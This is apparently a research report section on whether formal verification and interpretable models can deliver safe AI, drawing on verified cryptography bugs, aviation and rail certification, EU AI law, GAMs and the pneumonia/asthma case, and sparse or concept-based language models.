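When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because the GCC compiler had mistranslated it. Another compiler, Clang, crashed. CompCert was built to prevent mistranslations like GCC's.

HACL* has had several bugs in nine years of use. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that the team twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found faults in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to particular machines. Bhargavan helped create HACL* and now works at Cryspen, which maintains a newer library called libcrux.

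In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda came across a bug in libcrux while writing his own version of ML-DSA. He linked to a report of incorrect results on certain ARM servers (Valsorda, 2025). Bhargavan describes what appears to be the same bug and says it was his own mistake, in unverified fallback code that his newer test machines never ran.

In February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi, who had once written a tool for Project Everest, disclosed further bugs through his company, Symbolic Software, in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). He publicly objected to Cryspen marketing libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance". Bhargavan replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, and Kobeissi disputed that the same day.

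By June, Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, had counted thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library:

- Nine were in unverified code. One was a disagreement about byte order that caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging service Signal. Another could make the program reuse a number that it must use only once.
- Four were in the specifications and proofs. In ML-KEM, he found a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about how the program stores data. In ML-DSA, a wrong specification of multiplication undermined proofs that took it for granted.

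The four are more troubling because a customer would expect proof to have excluded them. However, a mistake in a specification doesn't always mean that the program gives wrong answers. The program may be correct but the proof worthless, so customers have paid for assurance they never received. Kobeissi's paper is a preprint by a party to the dispute, but his examples are specific enough for others to check.

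He finds the same types of failure at AWS, but AWS manages them with systematic documentation, proofs that rerun automatically and clearer statements of what the proofs cover. The documentation for s2n-bignum lists eleven risks that remain after a proof, such as another program calling a routine with numbers outside the permitted range. The library gained formal proofs that its running time doesn't reveal secrets only in late 2025. Until then, "verified" meant only that the answers were right, and Amazon relied on coding rules and tests to prevent timing leaks.

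Many failures would remain even if the arithmetic were perfectly proven. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied eight cryptographic libraries and classed only 27.2 per cent of their vulnerabilities as cryptographic. Another 37.2 per cent were memory errors, which proofs can also rule out, but only in the code they cover. Libraries contain a lot of code besides the arithmetic, and Project Everest never finished its proof of the "handshake" that sets up a connection between a browser and a website.

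### What a general AI assistant lacks

Verified cryptographic code is as useful as unverified code because the standard fixes the output of a Curve25519 routine to the last bit. A rival can be faster but can't give a better answer. AI companies, by contrast, compete mainly on giving better answers. An assistant with a proven limit would still have to match its rivals' writing, programming and advice, and proving the limit wouldn't improve any of these.

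An assistant also lacks an exact specification, because engineers can't define a harmless answer to a medical question the way they can define the product of two numbers. Exact specifications make cheap proofs possible. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that it cost $466.99 for an AI system to produce a proof for a library used in Signal.

AI also lacks cryptography's stability. A proof about P-256 stays useful for as long as websites use the curve, whereas AI companies replace their best models within months. Customers would also notice a different assistant, while a browser maker can swap in a verified routine without their noticing.

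General assistants share one of cryptography's advantages: they have enough users to spread the cost of a proof widely. Their developers could use this advantage to verify the parts of the system that have exact rules. AWS has already done something similar with the software that checks whether each request to its cloud is permitted. This software handles more than 1.2 billion requests a second, and AWS says the verified version is 50 per cent faster than the old one. It is a kind of gatekeeper, and it shows that checking every action need not be slow, although it only has to apply permissions that customers have already written down.

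## Formal methods in aviation and rail certification

No regulator required Amazon or Apple to verify their cryptography, but aircraft and railway companies can't put safety-critical software into service until an authority or an independent assessor accepts the evidence for it. Some of them use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software, so these industries are a good test of the claim that regulation creates demand for proof. Their history supports the narrower claim that regulators made verification compulsory and therefore expensive, and that a few companies found proof a cheaper way to do part of it.

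### Software levels in DO-178C

Aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada refer to the DO-178C standard when they certify airborne software, according to BUGSENG's *Software Verification for Airborne and Space Systems*. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst result its failure could have.

| Level | Worst result if the software fails |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft |
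| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew |
| D | Minor |
| E | No effect on safety |

According to *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas et al., 2018), fly-by-wire, warning and communication software at Airbus usually belongs to levels A to C, and maintenance software to D or E.

Engineers first write high-level requirements for the whole program and then low-level requirements, which at Airbus describe single functions in the code. They must show that the finished program meets both. They traditionally do this by running tests, and at level A the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose that software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels carry weight and at least one of two altimeters reads almost zero. Those three conditions have eight combinations,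 but four well-chosen tests are enough. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations and may need only 11 tests, so even the strictest testing can leave most combinations untried.

Verification is expensive. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. Airbus put verification at about 70 per cent of its software development costs in 2018.

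### How DO-333 lets proof replace tests

The previous version of the standard, DO-178B (1992), mentioned formal methods only as an "alternative method". DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C in 2011, explains how a company can use formal methods instead of some tests. The company may rely on proof for a few objectives or for most of them, or ignore the supplement and test everything.

A company that replaces tests with proof can't measure how much of the code its tests have exercised. It has to do four other things, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

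- prove every requirement, and justify every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can send;
- show that the requirements specify an output for every possible input;
- show that no output depends on data it shouldn't depend on;
- look for code that serves no requirement, by having people review it, because no practical tool can find all such code.

Military Embedded Systems adds that companies can meet these extra objectives with a mix of formal verification and reviews. Using proof therefore removes some manual work but also adds some, such as these reviews.

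Engineers usually prove properties of the source code rather than of the compiled program that tests run, so they also need evidence that the compiler has preserved those properties. This is partly why Airbus was moving to the CompCert compiler.

Formal methods will never replace all tests on the real hardware. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) explains that aircraft makers often develop new flight-control computers and their software together. Large test campaigns on those computers find faults in the hardware as well as the software. Without these tests, aircraft makers would have to find the hardware faults some other way.

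### Savings at Airbus and Dassault

Since 2002, Airbus has used "unit proof" in place of some unit tests (tests of single functions). An engineer writes down what must be true before and after a function runs. A programmer writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets these conditions. Airbus has used the method for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

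Brahmi and colleagues describe a function in a real driver that moves blocks of data around a computer's memory. The function reports whether a transfer has finished. It must return "busy" if the transfer is still running, "error" if it has stopped with a fault and "OK" otherwise. It must also read the hardware's status exactly once, since the status could change between readings. The tool proved the C code correct without human help. Software generated 78 per cent of the design, code and verification data for the component that contains this function.

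Published figures for the savings are disappointing. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus expert, write that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, but don't say how much less. In 2018 Airbus was aiming to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent with a new process that combined proof, automated testing and other analysis. It had not met that target, and though the team was "very confident" of reaching 50 per cent on two medium-sized projects, it had no definite measurements. Even a 50 per cent saving would apply only to design and unit verification, and some of it would come from better testing tools.

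Engineers at Dassault Aviation wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred assumptions in the flight-control software of the company's Falcon business jets. Most of these assumptions were simple limits on the range of a number. Checking them by hand took about a person-month for every release. An expert needed about as long to set up an automated proof, which other staff could then rerun on later versions.

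If set-up takes *s* person-months and each release takes *t* by the old method and *p* by proof, then proof takes less work overall once the number of releases exceeds *s*/(*t* − *p*). At Dassault *s* and *t* were both about one person-month and *p* was small, so the company saved nothing on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one. This saving is modest, but it contrasts with seL4, where small changes to the code could require months of new proof work. The properties Dassault proved were much simpler than a full description of what the software should do. A bounded AI system with a few fixed limits might need similarly little proof work for each release, provided its tools could recheck each new version automatically.

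Airbus began using unit proof nine years before DO-333 existed and had to persuade the authorities to accept it, which weakens the claim that regulation created this demand. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists Airbus's experience among the likely reasons the standards committee set up a formal-methods group in 2005. The others include growing discomfort with the limits of testing and software suppliers' investment in formal methods.

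But Airbus could save money on tests only because the authorities required so many. Without DO-178B, running fewer tests would have been cheapest. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) likewise lists lower cost, greater confidence and meeting certification objectives as reasons for an avionics company to use formal methods.

### Safety integrity levels on the railways

Railway engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. At SIL 4, which covers functions such as keeping trains apart, a dangerous failure should happen less than once in 100 million hours. It is impractical to confirm such a rate by running the system. To be 95 per cent confident of it, an operator would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take 1,000 computers running continuously for 34 years.

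The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, lists techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) and grades how strongly it recommends them. It recommends formal methods at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommends" them at SIL 3 and 4. A supplier that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify what it did instead, but it can still choose an approved combination of other techniques. Its successor, EN 50716, published in 2023, does not make proof compulsory either.

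### The B method

The best-known use of proof on a railway is in the safety-critical software of Paris metro line 14, a driverless line that opened in October 1998 and was called Météor during its development. Developers wrote this software with the B method, in which engineers prove a program correct as they build it.

They begin with an abstract model that contains variables, operations that change them and, as in the seL4 proof, an invariant. In a toy example, pos(*t*) is the section of track that train *t* occupies. The invariant *I* is that no two trains have the same position. An operation *S* moves train *t* to section *b*, under the precondition *P* that section *b* is empty. The engineers must then prove

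*I* ∧ *P* ⇒ [*S*]*I*,

where [*S*]*I* is the invariant with *b* in place of pos(*t*). In words, if no trains shared a section before the move, and the new section was empty, then no trains share a section afterwards. A statement like this is called a proof obligation. If an engineer forgets the precondition, the proof fails and exposes the mistake before anyone has written any code.

The engineers then refine the model towards something a computer can run. They might replace the list of positions with a table of flags, one for each section. They must prove that a flag is on exactly when a train is in that section, and that the detailed operation does only what the abstract one allows. After the last refinement, a tool translates the model into a programming language, in this case Ada.

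The B method takes less work than proving finished code because engineers can choose a design that is easy to prove. But the proof applies to the real system only if the abstract model matches it. If a real train is longer than a track section, two trains may still collide even though the toy model's invariant holds.

### Line 14 and the lines that followed

Developers wrote the safety software for Paris Métro Line 14 in about 115,000 lines of B, which tools translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised B, reported in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006) that the software had 27,800 proof obligations. The tools proved about 92 per cent of them automatically, and the rest took 7.1 person-months of work. The developers dropped unit tests for the proved software but still tested the system as a whole.

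The method's supporters say that nobody found a bug in the proved software during those tests or after the line opened. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes Claude Hennebert, a manager at the operator, RATP, as saying in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY, which sells the tool for the B method, adds that software first developed this way still controls the extended line. Both organisations had an interest in the method's success, and no published comparison shows how a similar line would have performed with software that was tested but not proved. Still, a serious fault would probably have appeared in more than 25 years of service.

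Later projects needed less human help. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a project with 158,000 lines of Ada, which Abrial's paper identifies as the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. Only 3.3 per cent of its 43,610 proof obligations needed a person, and these took 4.6 months of human work. In both projects a person proved a little over 300 of the difficult obligations a month, but the tools left fewer of them in the later project, so the human effort per line of Ada fell by about two-thirds. CLEARSY's own count for the shuttle is larger. Its *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists 256,653 lines of B and 62,056 proofs for the controllers of the track sections alone.

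New York's Canarsie line was a harder case. Siemens' *B in large scale projects* (2007) contrasts it with line 14, a new line whose software could look up tables calculated in advance. Canarsie was an old line under renovation, and its software had to calculate speed and energy continuously and load its configuration files while running. The mailing-list post says that the safety software on Canarsie's trains was larger than all of line 14's safety software. The post gives the labour as follows.

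| Work on the Canarsie software | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Writing the requirements formally | 28 |
| Refining the model into Ada code | 9 |
| Proofs that needed people | 9 |
| Functional tests | 9 |

According to these second-hand figures, the specification, code and proof together took less than four person-years for more than 86,000 lines. seL4's specification and proof took about three times as much effort for a tenth as much code. Much of the difference probably comes from the software itself, since train control uses simple data and machine-generated Ada tends to be long. The train-control project also used tools that others had paid to develop.

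Half of the labour went into stating the requirements. If an AI had done all the proofs with no human labour, the project would have needed 46 person-months instead of 55.

### Law, liability, savings and the customer

Four causes could explain why these companies chose proof.

**Legal duty** alone explains the least. Line 14 opened before the first edition of EN 50128 came out in 2001, and Airbus started using formal methods before DO-333. In both cases the software needed official approval, but no rule required a proof to get it. Later standards may have helped formal methods spread by making it easier for suppliers to get credit for using them.

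**Liability** gives all aircraft makers a reason to prevent accidents, but many rely on tests, so it can't easily explain why a few chose proof. Proof may not help much in court either. It shows that a program meets its specification, but accident victims can argue that the specification was unsafe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product and may therefore encourage software companies to take more care. They can respond with better tests, insurance or narrower terms of use rather than proof.

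Savings on testing best explain Airbus's use of formal proof. The savings depend on certification rules that make tests compulsory and allow a proof to replace some of them. If either condition were missing, proof would be an additional cost.

In Paris, the customer, the transit operator RATP, mattered most. Railway signalling traditionally used relays, which engineers designed to fail into a safe position. Computers cannot be relied on to fail safely in the same way, and *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) dates the use of formal methods to the arrival of computers in safety-critical applications. RATP therefore already had expertise in them before line 14.

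RATP also had a practical reason to use B on its own driverless line. Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021) traces the decision to Lyon's line D, where problems with the automatic pilot had affected the budget and schedule until 1992. RATP, the French national railway and a public research institute funded a five-year, €3 million programme to turn the prototype tool into an industrial one.

Few buyers are in RATP's position. It would run the line for decades, answer to the public for any accident, and employ engineers who understood the proofs, and it could make formal verification a condition of a large contract. A national grid operator is in a similar position and might also insist on a verified controller. An office that buys an AI assistant by monthly subscription lacks the expertise and bargaining power to do the same.

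### Why most certified software is still tested

Certification by itself does not seem to create strong demand for proof. Brahmi and colleagues report that in 2018 most avionics software still relied on informal specifications, peer reviews and handwritten tests, and that fully formal development was "still not quite tractable" for most products.

The railways have gone further, but not everywhere. *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods* (Lecomte, 2020) describes industrial applications as "still exceptions to the general rule". The usual explanations include a lack of trained staff, the difficulty of fitting proof into existing ways of working, and a lack of explicit market demand. Lecomte works for CLEARSY, which has an interest in describing that market as healthy, so the admission carries some weight.

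Testing has also worked well enough to weaken the case for replacing it. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B came out in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to airborne software that failed to implement its requirements. They add that errors in software already in service tend to be in the requirements, which proof doesn't correct. For example, the flight-control software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified, so a proof against the same requirements would have succeeded.

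A careful buyer could therefore conclude that proof is worthwhile only where it costs less than testing. That conclusion would do little to support a market in guaranteed-safe AI, whose supporters want people to pay for safety that tests can't provide.

### Machine learning in aircraft and trains

Neither DO-178C nor the rail standards suit neural networks. Engineers can't trace each of a network's millions of weights to a requirement the way they trace a line of ordinary code. Test coverage doesn't help either, because a typical network performs almost the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every input. One test can therefore run nearly all of the network's code without showing whether it will handle other inputs correctly.

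The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a different approach, which it calls learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and measures how well the trained model performs on data it has not seen. In November 2025, EASA published its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation. In its earlier guidance, EASA covered AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later.

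Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). The first version covers only models that developers train in advance and then freeze. An aircraft system under that version could not learn in flight, so a bounded system's inability to learn during use would not put it at a disadvantage in this market.

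Formal methods are optional here too. *ForMuLA*, a 2023 report by EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, studied them as one way of showing, for example, that a small change in a network's input can't cause a large change in its output. This approach allows proof, much as DO-178B did, but unlike DO-333, it doesn't yet specify which tests a successful proof will replace.

The railway software standard EN 50128 advised against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in safety-related software. The advice predates modern neural networks, but it suits SIL 4 engineering, which depends on knowing in advance what the software will do. The practical approach is to let a neural network suggest a speed or report an obstacle while conventional software, which engineers can prove correct, controls the brakes. Railway suppliers already know how to verify this conventional wrapper, but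 they still need another way to establish that the network detects obstacles.

### What AI laws reward

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves aircraft and trains to their own regulators, but it would probably cover the grid controller. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, keep detailed technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance.

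A proved upper limit on the probability of a blackout would be excellent evidence that a system meets such a threshold. But under the Act, the provider would still have to run the same tests and write the same documents as a rival with no proof. For most of the high-risk uses on this list, including electricity, the provider also assesses its own compliance, so there is no outside examiner whom a proof could persuade.

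The duties have also been postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026. It moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that started work on a verified controller because of the old deadline now has to wait another 16 months before its customers need to comply.

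American state laws do even less to reward proof. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois has turned to audits, which can establish whether a developer did what it promised and kept accurate records. This makes careless testing riskier for developers, but audits create demand for proof only if the law or the developer's own framework requires it. Developers who write their own frameworks have little reason to promise something so difficult.

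Proof is most likely to gain an advantage through technical standards. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A future standard for grid controllers could copy DO-333 and let a verified gatekeeper replace some of the tests on the model inside it. The Act also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a few successful verified controllers might raise what regulators expect of other providers. That would repeat the sequence in aviation, where practice came before the rule.

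Even then, the saving could be much smaller than Airbus's. Aircraft makers pay engineers to write tests by hand and run many of them on special hardware, whereas AI developers can automate most of their tests and run them cheaply. A rule that accepted simulated trials alone would therefore favour the general model. Proof would have the advantage if the rule also required evidence about attackers and rare conditions.

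## Interpretable models and the accuracy of black-box models

Certification engineers can't trace a neural network's weights to a requirement, but some other machine-learning models are simple enough for a person to read. A model is interpretable by design when its developers restrict its form so that people can follow how it reaches each prediction. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model doesn't come with a proof of safety, but its developers restrict its form partly for safety, and researchers have often measured how much that restriction reduces accuracy.

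### A prediction made by addition

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each fact about a case its own score and adds up the scores:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Each *x* is a fact, such as a patient's age, and each *f* is a curve learned from data. The starting score is β₀, and *g* converts the expected outcome into a score. If the outcome is yes or no, a total score of *s* means the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

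Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a model of this kind to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). The starting score is about −2.197, a 10 per cent risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. A patient with both, who is average in every other way, scores −2.197 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.847, a 30 per cent risk. A doctor can see that the fever contributed more than the patient's age, and can check either curve for mistakes.

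A plain GAM misses effects that depend on a combination of facts. GA²M, the version that Caruana and colleagues preferred, adds terms for selected pairs of facts, and people can read each term as a coloured chart. One chart shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The pneumonia data contained 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using data on about 296,000 patients, with 3,956 facts about each.

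They measured accuracy by AUC. For the pneumonia data, this is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a GAM with straight lines) | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
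| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are black boxes in practice. GA²M beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. Neural networks trained on the pneumonia data in a 1990s research project beat logistic regression by about 0.02, so GA²M was probably level with them. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same work, describes GA²M as equal to the best of those networks.

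The 1990s project never used its neural networks on patients. Another of its systems, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home. The researchers knew how to correct a neural network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead.

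GA²M also wrongly learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone who looked at its asthma term could see the error. Caruana and colleagues could set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. The earlier project had not noticed these two patterns.

A test on past patients can't expose such a mistake, because the test patients received the same special care. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC slightly while making it safer. The correction may also be incomplete. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a fact and retraining the model changes the curves for related facts. Wheezing is among the 46 facts, so its curve could absorb part of asthma's effect.

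Additive models also become harder to read as they grow. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will study them all. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much they affect the prediction for a particular patient, which usually leaves fewer than 100 to consider. This helps a doctor question one prediction, but a dangerous term that affects predictions for few patients could go unnoticed for a long time.

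### Rudin's case against the trade-off

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that the most accurate model for a task must be a black box, an assumption many researchers make. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is mainly concerned with structured data, meaning tables whose columns measure something meaningful, such as age or income. On such data, she writes, complicated and simple models often do not differ significantly in performance.

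Her experience came partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team improved accuracy much more by using interpretable models to find errors in the data and correcting them.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with just three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person

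- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- has more than three previous offences.

The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Staff are also less likely to make mistakes when using the short model. If a form has 130 answers and staff have a 1 per cent chance of entering each one wrongly, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

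This comparison suggests that COMPAS is poor value, but it is weak evidence about black boxes in general. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which used data from the credit-scoring company FICO, is a better test, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

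She explains such ties with what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f* and *L*\* is the lowest error of any model, the set contains every model that comes within a small margin ε of the best:

*R*(ε) = { *f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε }

Because data are limited, very different models can fit them almost equally well. If the set of such models is large and varied, it probably includes some simple ones.

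The pneumonia results fit this explanation. At the average death rate, about 470 of the test patients would have died, so an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The AUCs of all five models are within 0.015 of each other. Testing the models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise than this standard error implies, but the data still can't show with much confidence which of the closest models is better.

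Rudin presents this as a reason to expect accurate simple models, not as a proof that they exist. It is most persuasive for outcomes that depend on many unrecorded factors, such as a future arrest or a loan default, because even the best model makes many errors in predicting them. A photograph usually contains everything needed to recognise a bird, so missing information explains fewer of a simple model's errors.

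Even when a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, and searching the Florida data in under a minute required new mathematics. Developers also have to decide what the model's users would find interpretable. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped him. Most of the extra work for an interpretable model may therefore come before anyone uses it, much as it did for seL4.

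### Tabular benchmarks since 2025

Rudin wrote before the latest methods for tabular data appeared. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern relative of GA²M. The table gives AUC with default settings on two of the datasets. Bioresponse concerns the biological activity of molecules, and Diabetes130US contains hospital records of people with diabetes.

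| Model | Bioresponse | Diabetes130US |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.852 | 0.659 |
| Random forest | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.872 | 0.648 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.873 | 0.662 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.872 | 0.671 |

The EBM came last of these five on the molecules and third on the hospital records. Tuning the models and combining several versions of each reduced its gap to XGBoost on Bioresponse from 0.021 to 0.010. A gap of 0.010 means that XGBoost ranks one more pair in every hundred correctly. Two datasets can't establish the average gap, but they support a weaker version of Rudin's claim, that interpretability reduces accuracy on many tables but usually only slightly.

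The gap may be growing again because of pretrained tabular models. These neural networks train on many tables and can then make predictions from a new one with little or no further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developers of one such model, claims that its strongest version leads every model outside the TabPFN family on TabArena by more than 200 Elo points. A 200-point lead in Elo, a rating system from chess, means winning about three in four comparisons.

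An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that beat the EBM by 0.001 on every dataset would have an enormous Elo lead, but hardly any hospital would notice. A lender that makes millions of loans might, since ranking borrowers slightly better could save more than the model costs. Such a lender will lose more money by using an interpretable model each time black-box models improve, unless interpretable models improve equally fast.

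### Images and text

A pixel or word has little meaning alone, so developers can't simply give each one a curve. One alternative for images is a prototype network, whose last layer compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. A network that identifies birds might match a bird's head and throat to those of a sparrow in the training pictures. Rudin reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train. But an opaque neural network still computes the similarities, so a user can see which two heads the network matched but not what made them similar.

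Concept bottleneck models work on both images and text. A neural network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as "legal language", and a simple model then uses only those estimates. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this often reduces accuracy because the bottleneck discards any useful information that the list of concepts leaves out. Developers can let the missing information through a second, unlabelled channel, but each prediction then depends partly on something that nobody can interpret.

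### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inner workings of a language model readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the numbers that connect one part of a network to another) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

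The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The parts that remained, called a circuit, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records which type it is, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text.

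The researchers also predicted a failure by reading a circuit. One model estimated its current depth in nested lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. If general models become 13 times cheaper each year, the faster of the recent estimates, that difference equals about two to three years of progress. At the slowest estimated rate, it equals nine to thirteen years.

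Better software and training methods could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues write that sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They also report trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, and use them to study ordinary models.

The researchers fully examined only three circuits, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some hope of automating this work. It finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. Its test models were also small.

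### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable AI, took a less demanding approach and lost much less performance. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters. The company said in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that users could trace any of the model's output to the input, human concepts and training data, and that turning concepts up or down could replace thousands of safety training examples.

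Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design. The company labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a word, its internal state passes through a module that splits it into three parts, and the score of each possible word is

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

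The known concepts have human labels, the model learns the unknown ones during training, and the remainder covers whatever neither group captures. Because the parts add up exactly, a user can see how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score, as in a GAM.

Madsen and colleagues compared the model with others of similar size on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Average score |
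|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

All six rivals used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so interpretability can't explain the whole gap. Some of it came from ordinary mistakes, such as including too little mathematics and code in the training data. But these rivals were far behind the frontier when the paper appeared in August 2026, and the figures are the company's own.

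To isolate the effect of interpretability, the company trained smaller models with and without the concept module. It concludes that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. This is partly because the list of concepts is fixed, so the module makes up 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) shows how much interpretability can add to a small model. Its four interpretable designs added between 17 and 132 per cent more parameters to a baseline of 4.2 million.

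The conclusion is less secure for frontier-sized models. The company's fitted curves imply that, given unlimited training, models with the module would make smaller errors than models without it. This is hard to believe, and the estimates have wide margins of error. A better test would be to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same data.

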